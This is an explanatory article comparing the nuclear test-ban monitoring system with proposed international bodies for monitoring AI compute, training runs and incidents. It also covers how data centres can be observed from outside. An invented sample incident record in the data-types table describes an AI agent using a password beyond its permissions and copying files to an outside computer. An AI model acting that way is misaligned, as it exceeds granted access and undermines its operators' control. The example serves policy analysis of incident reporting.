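# A Shared International Monitoring Data System for AI, Modelled on the Nuclear Test-Ban System

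## What does the test-ban monitoring system do, and what would an AI version collect?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans nuclear explosions by anyone, anywhere. The treaty provides for a worldwide network of sensors, the International Monitoring System (IMS), so that members can tell whether someone has broken the ban. The IMS sends its measurements to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna, which processes them and makes them available to every member state, along with its own analysis. Each government, not the centre, decides whether a nuclear test took place.

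A similar system for AI would collect data on the computers that train and run models, on the training itself, and on serious incidents, and would give all its members the same data. No such system exists yet. Whether one could work depends partly on the physical traces that computation leaves, which differ from those of an explosion, and partly on what governments and companies would agree to share.

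### How the test-ban system works

The body that runs the system is formally a preparatory commission, though it uses the name of the organisation that will replace it, the CTBTO. As of July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it (CTBTO, 2026). The commission has nearly 300 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year. The treaty is not in force because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States, Russia and China. The network therefore runs provisionally, and the states that have signed already receive its data.

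The network uses four technologies. Three detect and locate explosions by recording waves that travel through the ground, the oceans or the air. The fourth samples the air for radioactive traces, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. The treaty fixes the number of facilities of each type, and the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number that had met its technical standards and been certified by the end of 2025.

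| Facility | What it detects | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | Shock waves in the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | Sound in the air, too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive particles and gases in the air | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | Radioactivity in samples from the stations | 16 | 14 |
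| Total | | 337 | 307 |

The CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026) still put the total at 307 in July 2026. An American infrasound station in Antarctica was certified on 5 October, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026).

Host states own and operate the stations, under the authority of the CTBTO's secretariat. Fifty of the planned seismic stations form a primary network that sends data continuously to the centre in Vienna. The other 120 are auxiliary and send data when the centre requests it. Software compares the signals from different stations to estimate when and where an event happened and how large it was. Human analysts then review the results.

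Under the treaty's protocol (CTBTO, 2023), the centre also screens events against standard criteria, marks those that look natural or non-nuclear, and scores how well each event meets the criteria. A state can ask the centre to apply the state's own criteria too, and the output then counts as that state's product. The centre provides its own products "without prejudice to final judgements" on the nature of any event. The states make those judgements, and many run a national data centre to study what the centre sends them.

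### One test, from signal to judgment

North Korea's nuclear test of 3 September 2017 is a useful example because conclusive evidence never arrived. The timings come from the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017). Thirty-six seismic stations contributed to an automatic detection at 03:30 UTC in the area of North Korea's test site, with an estimated magnitude of 5.8. Member states received the data immediately and the first automatic analysis about an hour later, followed by more refined automatic results over the next few hours.

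The organisation's public language that day was careful. Lassina Zerbo, then its head, reported an "unusual seismic event" in a CTBTO statement (2017), gave its coordinates, and said his staff would brief member states the same day. Reuters' *CTBTO says North Korea nuclear test 'much larger' than previous events* (2017) reports that he declined at a news conference to guess whether the device was a hydrogen bomb, as North Korea had said.

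The analysts' reviewed bulletin, issued on 5 September, drew on 131 seismic stations, two hydroacoustic stations and one infrasound station, and narrowed the location to an area of 109 square kilometres. Further analysis raised the magnitude to 6.1. The CTBTO concluded that the event was consistent with a man-made explosion, but only airborne radioactivity could establish that it was nuclear. That evidence had come two weeks after North Korea's first test, in 2006, when a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, found traces of the radioactive gas xenon-133, according to the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. In 2017 the stations found no such evidence, and by the following April the organisation saw very little chance that they ever would.

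National experts could judge the event without waiting for xenon measurements. NORSAR, the Norwegian observatory that serves as Norway's national data centre, called it an underground nuclear test and estimated its yield at 120 kilotons of TNT, eight times NORSAR's figure for the Hiroshima bomb. NORSAR's *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017) shows a Norwegian station's recording of the event below the same station's recordings of the five earlier North Korean tests. A government could also use its own intelligence and North Korea's announcement to reach a conclusion that the Vienna centre had no mandate to reach.

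### Seven features

The designers of an AI monitoring system could adopt some parts of this arrangement just by agreeing to them, but other parts depend on what they want to measure. It helps to consider seven features separately.

1. A signal that reaches sensors whoever causes it. An underground explosion sends waves through the earth whether or not the country responsible cooperates. North Korea has never signed the treaty, and the network detected all six of its declared tests.

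2. An agreed list of sensors with known coverage. The treaty's protocol lists the stations and their locations, so members can work out what the network would miss. Robert Floyd, the organisation's current head, put the limit at explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT in a statement from the CTBTO (2026), roughly 3 per cent of the yield at Hiroshima.

3. Continuous collection. Recording does not begin with an accusation, so there is a record from before anyone had a reason to look. There are gaps in practice: the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) gives average data availability of about 88 per cent for the primary seismic network in 2024.

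4. Data that members can show to be free of tampering. A state that operates a station on its own soil might one day want to alter what the station recorded. The treaty therefore provides for procedures to authenticate the data.

5. Equal access for members. Every member has the same right to the raw and processed data, whatever its wealth or technical skill. A right of access is of little use without equipment and trained staff, which is why the CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* offers both to states that lack them. Seventeen states have set up or revived a national data centre since the programme began in 2022.

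6. No verdict by the technical body. The centre can describe an event as consistent with an explosion. It does not find that a state has broken the treaty.

7. Operation before the treaty is in force. The network was only 60 per cent operational when it detected the 2006 test, and its legal basis is still provisional today.

The network's known coverage mattered in February 2026, when the United States accused China of carrying out a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Floyd first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later, in a second statement from the CTBTO (2026), he added that it had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart and far below the 500-tonne level, and that these data alone could not show the cause with confidence. An American official said the Chinese test had a magnitude of about 2.75, according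 to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). China's ambassador in Vienna rejected the accusation, citing Floyd's first statement, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported. Both countries have signed the treaty and have access to the same measurements, but these could not settle a dispute about events below the network's threshold.

### What there is to measure in AI

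Developers train an AI model with software that works through a very large body of text, images or other material and adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve its output. One such long computation is called a training run. Using the finished model to answer users or do other work is called inference. Training and inference both require compute, a term for the computing work and for the chips that do it.

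The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. The size of a training run is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

If 25,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they perform 10^19 a second and reach 10^26 after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Some AI rules use 10^26 operations as a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty such as reporting applies. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are the most likely to cross it. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

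The CTBT prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, as the CTBTO points out, so an explosion's magnitude affects whether the network can detect it but not whether it was lawful. Under a compute threshold for AI, by contrast, whether a training run is permitted can depend entirely on its size, and a 20 per cent error in a FLOP count could move the run across the threshold.

An AI monitoring system might pool three kinds of data. Compute data describe where the chips are, how many there are and how heavily they are used. Training-run data describe a particular project. Incident data describe events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm, or escaped its operators' control. The records below are invented, and a real system would need to define each field much more precisely.

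| Kind of data | Sample record |
|---|---|
| Compute | Data centre in country A, 1–7 March. Installed: 30,000 AI chips of a stated type. Average number active: 27,500. Average power draw: 42 megawatts. Source: electricity meter and chip counters. |
| Training run | Developer B. Start: 4 March. End: 28 June. Chips: 25,000. Total: 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Product: general-purpose language model. Source: developer's declaration. |
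| Incident | Developer B, 12 July, 14:20 UTC. During an internal test, an AI agent used a password outside its permissions and copied files to an outside computer. Staff cut its access after 50 minutes. Known harm: none. Source: developer's report. |

Of these, the compute record looks most like the data from a seismic station. It consists of instrument readings, which can be collected every week without anyone deciding that something important has happened. However, it does not show what the chips were used for. The same chips can train a model one week and serve customers the next, and a power meter alone may not distinguish the two.

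The training-run record gives the purpose of the computing, and a member state could check it against the compute record. If a site kept 25,000 chips busy for 116 days and its operator declared a run of half the expected size, the state would want to know what the rest of the computing was for. The explanation might be innocent, such as inefficient software or a large volume of inference. The test-ban system also combines two kinds of data: seismic stations show that there was an explosion, and radionuclide stations can show that it was nuclear. Both of those come from sensors, however, while the training-run record comes from the company whose conduct is in question.

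Incident data fit the test-ban model even less well. Somebody has to notice the event, judge it serious enough to record, and describe it in terms that people in other countries will understand the same way. Seismometers of the same design give comparable readings of an earthquake, but companies could easily disagree about whether the password episode in the table was an incident at all. A low count might mean that a developer's systems are safe or that its staff seldom look for incidents.

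### A data system is not an inspectorate

Proposals for international control of AI often borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is also in Vienna but does a different job from the test-ban organization. The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material from declared peaceful uses to weapons. States declare their material and facilities to the agency, and its inspectors visit, measure and take samples. The agency then draws conclusions about each state it inspects. Its governing board can find a state in breach of its obligations and report it to the UN Security Council. The agency keeps much of what its inspectors learn confidential, even from other member states.

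A data system needs less access than an inspection system and shares more of its information. A seismometer in another country can record a blast without anyone from Vienna entering the suspected test site, and all members receive the recording. But members must interpret the data themselves, and the system cannot itself look more closely at something suspicious.

The CTBT combines the two, but inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. Any member will then be able to request an on-site inspection based on IMS data, its own national technical means (tools such as satellites), or both. The Executive Council, a body of 51 member states, would have 96 hours to decide, and approval would need at least 30 votes. A team of up to 40 people could then search an area of no more than 1,000 square kilometres, normally for up to 60 days. For now the organisation can only rehearse, as it did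 in November 2026, when about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a mock inspection in Namibia. Floyd described the exercise in an interview, Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). Only the data system has worked in real use, through six North Korean tests.

Data collection is harder to separate from inspection for AI than for nuclear tests. A seismometer can detect an explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a counter that records how many operations a chip performs has to be in or near the chip, inside a company's building. Somebody also has to install the counter and check that it still works. A system meant only to collect data could therefore need much of the access that an inspector would.

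## What monitoring bodies have been proposed for AI?

Researchers have published several designs for an international body that would collect data on AI. Most would also enforce a rule, such as a limit on the size of training runs, so the body would have to judge the data itself or have a small group of governments do so. None of the main designs clearly follows the nuclear test-ban system, in which every member gets the same measurements and draws its own conclusions.

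### The Global AI Monitoring Network

The design closest to the test-ban system is a new treaty organisation for AI, proposed by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* Its structure and dealings with industry would draw on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and its technical architecture on the CTBTO. The proposal came out of a research sprint in April 2026, at which about 60 arms-control professionals, researchers and students worked with treaty data from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre.

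The organisation would have three layers. A Global AI Monitoring Network would continuously collect data on electricity use on power grids, semiconductor exports, and patterns in the requests that software sends to cloud services. It would also collect telemetry that companies volunteer, meaning measurements that equipment records and sends automatically. On-site inspections would back up the network. Inspectors could visit after an anomaly in the data, at a member state's request, or routinely at the largest facilities. The third layer would be automatic triggers, which would allow a challenge inspection without any state having to accuse another.

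This network would depend mostly on records kept by others, such as utility meter readings, customs export files and cloud company logs, whereas a seismic station measures ground motion directly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect states to do some of the monitoring on their own, using national technical means. Other members would see the results only if the monitoring state chose to share them.

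The proposal also does not specify who would receive the network's data or who would decide that a reading was anomalous. It includes "multilateral information sharing", which could mean anything from a common data feed to an annual summary. The automatic triggers would partly settle in advance what counts as anomalous, because somebody has to choose the reading that sets them off. Andersson Sundén and colleagues list calibrating the triggers as part of the remaining work.

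They base their case for this arrangement on the centre's database, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They sorted the mechanisms by who inspects. Under some treaties, the parties inspect each other. After the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Other treaties create an organisation with its own inspectors or use an existing organisation's inspectors.

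Parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time and relied on an institution's inspectors 4.9 per cent of the time. Parties to multilateral treaties relied on institutional inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of the parties' own inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate and should rely mainly on continuous monitoring.

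That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on few cases. The whole database has 99 mechanisms, so 4.9 per cent of the bilateral ones is at most four cases, and one or two more treaties could have changed the ratio a good deal. More than half of the multilateral cases had no institutional inspectors. The figures also measure what negotiators chose, not how well it worked.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out three weaknesses in the comparison with arms control. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge which capabilities are dangerous. Inspectors at the existing agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. And AI changes so much every 6 to 24 months that inspection rules would need constant revision.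 A body that only passed on data could leave the judgment about dangerous capabilities to its members and might need fewer expensive experts, but it would still have to keep changing what it measured. The proposal deliberately does not address whether the United States and China would accept such a treaty.

### A technical body under two governments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval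 and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither.

These are low limits. The cluster of 25,000 chips in the earlier example would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the estimate Scher and colleagues use, so the agreement would have prohibited it.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a developer that wanted to carry out a run between the two limits would have to send the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical arm, a report that included its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff would get supervised access to the data, with a log of what they looked at, and might have to examine the material in person at the developer's secure site. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run. The technical body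 would then monitor the run and could ask for data on the model at particular checkpoints.

The coalition would also try to find the world's existing AI chips. Scher and colleagues list supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers as ways to locate them. Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, because tamper-resistant devices for monitoring chip use remotely are not ready.

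If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, a cluster at the 16-chip limit would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only about 18 days to reach 10^22. A small cluster outside the monitored facilities could therefore still carry out a run that required approval. Better training methods would weaken the limit further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, the 16 chips could achieve in about ten weeks what would once have taken them five years. This is one reason why the draft restricts some AI research as well as training.

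Most of this information would go to a technical body overseen by an Executive Council, whose founding members are the United States and China. In MIRI's account, council members can delegate tasks to the technical body or veto its decisions. Other powerful states might join the council later, but Scher and colleagues prefer a small one that can change the agreement quickly. They also want both powers to be able to verify compliance independently, much as states under the CTBT use their own means to reach their own conclusions. But a small country with a limited intelligence service would probably learn far less under this agreement than it does from the CTBT's data centre in Vienna.

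If the coalition discovered a prohibited project, its members could use diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then escalate to other ways of disrupting the work. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse and risk leaking sensitive information through verification. They suggest introducing it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A shared data system would fit better into those early stages than into the finished agreement.

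*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an older treaty draft with the same upper limit but much less institutional structure. It would ban systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. States would report the size and location of their large concentrations of advanced hardware to "relevant international authorities". After joining the treaty, they would negotiate over an agency to verify compliance. They would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. The draft also commits states to share monitoring information in good faith, but provides no common system for doing so.

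### Agencies that check national regulators

An international body could also check how governments regulate AI companies, rather than inspecting the companies itself. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization of this kind, modelled on the bodies that set standards for aviation and shipping. National regulators would supervise companies, and the organisation would certify countries whose regulation met international standards. Participating states would refuse imports that involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

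This arrangement would keep most international officials from seeing frontier developers' secrets. Trager and colleagues warn that states might otherwise try to use a monitoring organisation to obtain the technology. The arrangement would also limit what the organisation knew. Chip tracking is optional in the plan, so the organisation might learn a lot about a country's regulation but little about its computers. The plan does not cover AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

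Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also starts with national regulation but proposes collecting more technical data. Companies would tell their government about planned frontier training runs, security measures, large data centres and safety test results. Over time, auditors of the largest data centres would receive detailed, anonymised reports on how the chips were used.

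Belfield describes one way to produce such reports, taken from earlier work by Yonadav Shavit. An auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to a randomly chosen chip. If the chip does not respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The method is attractive to companies because the auditor learns nothing about the content of the computation. But a chip serving customers could also be busy, so the auditor would need other information to tell a secret training run from ordinary business.

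An International AI Agency would then harmonise the national regimes and monitor whether they complied with common safeguards. Like the IAEA, it would also spread the benefits of the technology. Belfield expects it to develop from the existing network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would start with joint tests and later move on to trial audits and inspections of data centres.

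Countries without an agency-certified regime would be unable to import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this restriction could work because so few companies make them. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. A government that expected to be refused certification would have a motive to withhold data to avoid losing access to chips, whereas a state that sends seismic readings to Vienna runs no comparable risk.

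The scheme depends on AI progress continuing to require more and more compute. Belfield says the scheme would be much less compelling if algorithms became much more efficient, or if developers could spread a training run over many sites. He expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. The US government has already rescinded one of the measures they would have built on, the 2023 executive order that required companies to report large training runs.

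*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would give the safety institutes more direct power. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of the institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The IAEA cannot pause a nuclear programme and, as Trager and colleagues note, only refers violations to the Security Council.

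In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published on the law and policy site Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue for constraints on frontier AI development and deployment that allow for verification, reporting and independent auditing. Because an auditor has to reach a finding, this approach is closer to the IAEA's work than to the CTBTO's.

### A pause button for compute

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that governments could use to prevent training runs above a chosen size. Chips might have a tamper-proof cap on how many operations they can perform, or might need a licence to keep working. Governments would also restrict chip exports and could limit production.

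Other parts of the plan would generate data. A global registry would track AI chips from the factory to their owners. Companies that sell chips or computing time would have to check who their customers are, much as banks do. These measures are meant to reveal compute use above the agreed limit and stop black-market sales.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the scheme to income tax. Tax law defines how much people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors later look for evasion. Similarly, international rules would set the compute limit, and chip licences and customer checks would prevent most violations. Auditors would examine supply chains and compute logs afterwards, and regulators could seize chips or fine data centres that broke the rules.

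A data system could adopt only the registry. If all members could consult it, each could see which countries had enough chips for a large training run, though not whether anyone had started one. A state that saw 30,000 chips arrive at a site with no declared purpose could then point its own satellites there.

The compute limit would have to change as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts revise it regularly. The panel could lower the limit when a model matched the previous best performance on a broad set of tests with less compute. These tests are still imprecise, so the limit would need a large safety margin. The plan does not assume that the necessary technology, institutions or political will exist today, and the hardware changes are especially far from ready.

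### A narrow treaty and a common form for incidents

Daniel Stauffacher of the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva thinks a binding agreement can attract wide support only if it covers very little. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) uses banking regulation as his model. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global system, and continued to regulate other banks as they saw fit.

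The equivalent for AI would be a treaty on two dangers: the loss of human control over the most advanced systems, and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. It would apply only to systems that took about 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP to train and had shown capabilities well beyond earlier ones. States would keep full control over most other matters. A middle tier of voluntary technical cooperation would include common methods for testing models and common formats for reporting incidents.

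A common format would help with cases like the password episode in the earlier table. If every developer had to fill in the same fields, experts in different countries could at least compare the reports. But the formats are in the voluntary part of Stauffacher's plan, not its binding core, so a developer could adopt the form and still report nothing. He suggests that the safety institutes, the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union host this technical work, but he does not propose a central body to collect the reports and send them to governments.

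Stauffacher gives more thought than most to countries without frontier developers. He cites a UN count of 118 countries that belong to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance, and argues that they will reject new obligations unless they also get better access to AI. He would offer them shared regional computing centres, open models that anyone can use, and help adapting existing models. Monitoring data could be a fourth benefit, as it is in the test-ban system, and would probably cost less than the other three.

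Stauffacher's plan also relies on AI infrastructure remaining civilian, easy to identify and fairly stable, an assumption he acknowledges events have weakened. During hostilities in the Gulf in June 2026, large data centres came under attack because their computing supported one side's military operations, and the damage disrupted banks and transport in countries that were not involved. Capable models are also moving from large data centres to smaller devices. He concludes that governments should act soon, while the most advanced AI is still concentrated in places they can find.

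The choice of limit determines which training runs a data system would have to record. The cluster of 25,000 chips would reach MIRI's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP in just over a day, but would need 116 days to reach the bottom of Stauffacher's range and more than three years to reach the top. A system using MIRI's limit would therefore have to follow many more developers. One using Stauffacher's range might receive only a few reports a year, and would miss any dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below the limit.

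### A database that anyone could read

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines which of 24 existing IAEA methods would work for AI and how hard each would be to adopt. Krawec finds the agency's Open Source Information System the most promising for the near future. Twice a day, this software gathers news reports, government publications, scientific articles, social media posts and other public material that may bear on nuclear programmes. It tags each item by country and facility, and analysts then correct the tags and discard irrelevant items.

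A version for AI could collect model announcements, research papers, company disclosures, patents and shipping data on computer hardware. Krawec would make the database public. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company, which is a large advantage over every treaty described above. However, Krawec accepts that its coverage would be incomplete, because it would contain only information that was already public or had been leaked.

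Krawec rates voluntary reports by companies as moderately feasible. These reports might cover compute use, known cases of misuse and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. Krawec gives complete inventories of each data centre's hardware a low rating, because they would require an international authority with the power to demand them. The inventories would be the most useful data for estimating a country's capacity to train AI, but companies would submit them in confidence, as states do with their declarations to the IAEA, so other countries would not see them.

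The IAEA compares what states declare with what its inspectors find and with information from other sources, and Krawec attributes much of its success to this cross-checking. For AI, a public database would be one source for such a comparison, and companies could provide another, for instance through the Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures that *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes.

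### Who would receive the data, and who would judge them?

| Design | Data | Source of the data | Who receives them | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban system | Seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide measurements | Treaty's own network of stations | All member states | Each state | States decide; inspections possible once the treaty is in force |
| Global AI Monitoring Network (Andersson Sundén and colleagues) | Power use, chip exports, cloud use, voluntary telemetry | Probably utilities, customs offices and companies | Not specified | Not specified, but anomalies can trigger inspections | On-site inspection |
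| Coalition Technical Body (Scher and colleagues) | Code, training data, FLOP estimates, chip locations and use | Developers, chip owners, intelligence agencies | Technical body and inspectors | Mainly the United States and China | Refusal of a run, sanctions, disruption of the project |
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | Notices of training runs, data-centre usage, safety tests | Companies | National regulators and auditors, with monitoring by the agency | National regulators for companies, the agency for countries | Loss of access to advanced chips |
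| Conditional treaty (*International Agreements on AI Safety*) | Audits of models, security and governance | Developers above a compute threshold | Network of AI safety institutes | The same network | Pause in development |
| Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Chip registry, customer checks, compute logs | Chip makers, sellers and data centres | Regulators and auditors | Regulators | Blocked runs, seizures, fines |
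| Narrow treaty (Stauffacher) | Incident reports in a common, voluntary format | Not specified, probably developers and states | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Public database (Krawec) | News, research, company disclosures, patents, shipping records | Public sources | Everyone | Each reader | Nothing automatic |
| Compute cap, 2023 (Miotti) | Size and location of large hardware concentrations | States | International authorities, with an agency to follow | States at first, later the agency | Investigation, report to the Security Council |
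| Certification of countries, 2023 (Trager and colleagues) | Quality of national regulation, possibly chip ownership | National regulators | International AI Organization | The same organisation | Trade restrictions |

None of the AI designs in the table would send monitoring data to every state and let each state judge the data for itself. Krawec's database comes closest to equal access, but it would contain only public information. The Global AI Monitoring Network comes closest in how it would collect data, but its members might not all see that data. An unusual reading could also trigger a site inspection before any government had formed a view.

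Timing explains part of the difference. An explosion is over by the time a seismometer records it, so governments can take days or weeks to decide what happened. A training run can last for months, and many of these designs are meant to stop a dangerous run before it finishes or even starts. That requires someone with the authority to refuse permission, and it is hard to see how the 188 states that have signed the CTBT could exercise that authority together by looking at the same data.

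Much of the recent work also concentrates on the United States and China. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores how the two countries could turn their goals for AI into specific claims that each could check, through oversight, technical proofs or monitoring of infrastructure. It notes that some of the methods are much more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing. The Uppsala figures suggest that if the two countries reached an agreement, they would be more likely to inspect each other than to set up an institution. Other states might then receive no data.

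AI monitoring data can also be more sensitive than test-ban data. A seismic recording of a North Korean test is of little help to a country that wants to build a bomb, but a frontier developer's code could help a rival train a similar model. MIRI's draft puts the code in the same report as the estimated FLOP, although the estimate would be much less dangerous to share. Krawec separates public information from confidential inventories, but the designs lack a clear category between the two, equivalent to the test-ban network's readings, for measurements that companies would not publish but every member state could see.

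## What can be observed from outside a data centre?

An AI model is software, so it has no physical signature like the shock waves of a nuclear test. However, it runs on chips housed in buildings, the largest of which need as much electricity as a city. Outsiders can find such a building and estimate its capacity, but it is much harder for them to tell what the chips are doing.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data centre. Five need little or no help from the country under suspicion: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two need special hardware, such as chips that report their own location.

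Wasil and colleagues had in mind governments that watch each other. A shared system, however, would have to rely mostly on commercial images, public documents and records that governments are willing to hand over, because they seldom want to reveal how good their satellites are or who their informants are.

### Buildings, cooling and heat

The research group Epoch AI already runs a public database of AI data centres, built from satellite images, building permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation distinguishes a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

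The cooling equipment also gives an idea of the site's size. Analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They then calculate the IT power, meaning the power available to the computing equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit document. But for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the method gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken another kind of cooler for cooling towers.

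Several kinds of evidence together are more reliable than one. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared three estimates of the power used at Colossus 2, a very large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The estimates were at least 830 megawatts based on a company filing, about 850 based on the cooling equipment and about 900 based on the power-generating equipment.

Satellite images can also show when a company's announcements are wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the construction of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 its builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows parts of the foundations still missing, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August. Aerial photographs of xAI's first Colossus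 site, also in Memphis, showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, when the company had permission for 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

Both discoveries concerned construction or outdoor equipment. Once a data centre is finished, its exterior changes little, and the cars outside show only that staff are at work. Ordinary images do not show the chips, although pictures taken during construction may show how many rows of equipment are planned.

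Thermal images might show whether a finished building is in use. Wasil and colleagues considered them particularly promising, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a site has started operating. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects this to be fine enough to show useful detail at data centres, but leaves the testing to future research. Even a very good thermal image would not show whether chips are training a model or running one for customers, because they turn nearly all their electricity into heat either way.

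The coverage of the public data is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Members of the test-ban treaty, by contrast, know roughly what their network would miss. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States. Smaller sites are harder to find, and some standard Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of chips have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

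The tenant can be as hard to identify as the equipment. AI companies often rent computing from other companies under secret agreements, so observers may correctly estimate a building's capacity without learning whose models are trained there.

A shared monitoring body could buy and analyse these images for all its members, including states that could not afford to do so alone. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, and interpreting it takes training. But a joint list of sites might also help an attacker. Images are good enough to compare data centres in different countries. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the computing capacity of a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2.

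### Chip shipments and sales

Customs records can show where AI chips go before anyone installs them. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden rise in a region's imports of advanced chips, well beyond what its declared data centres need. Governments already follow up some sensitive exports. Under the American Blue Lantern programme, officials check certain defence sales before and after shipment to confirm who is using the goods.

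Governments already collect customs data, so sharing them might be cheaper than building a new network of sensors. But the records cover only chips that cross a border. The Horinger site uses Huawei's Ascend chips, and Chinese chips installed in China would not appear in import statistics. A customs entry also records a sale to a country or company, and may not mention the building where the chips end up.

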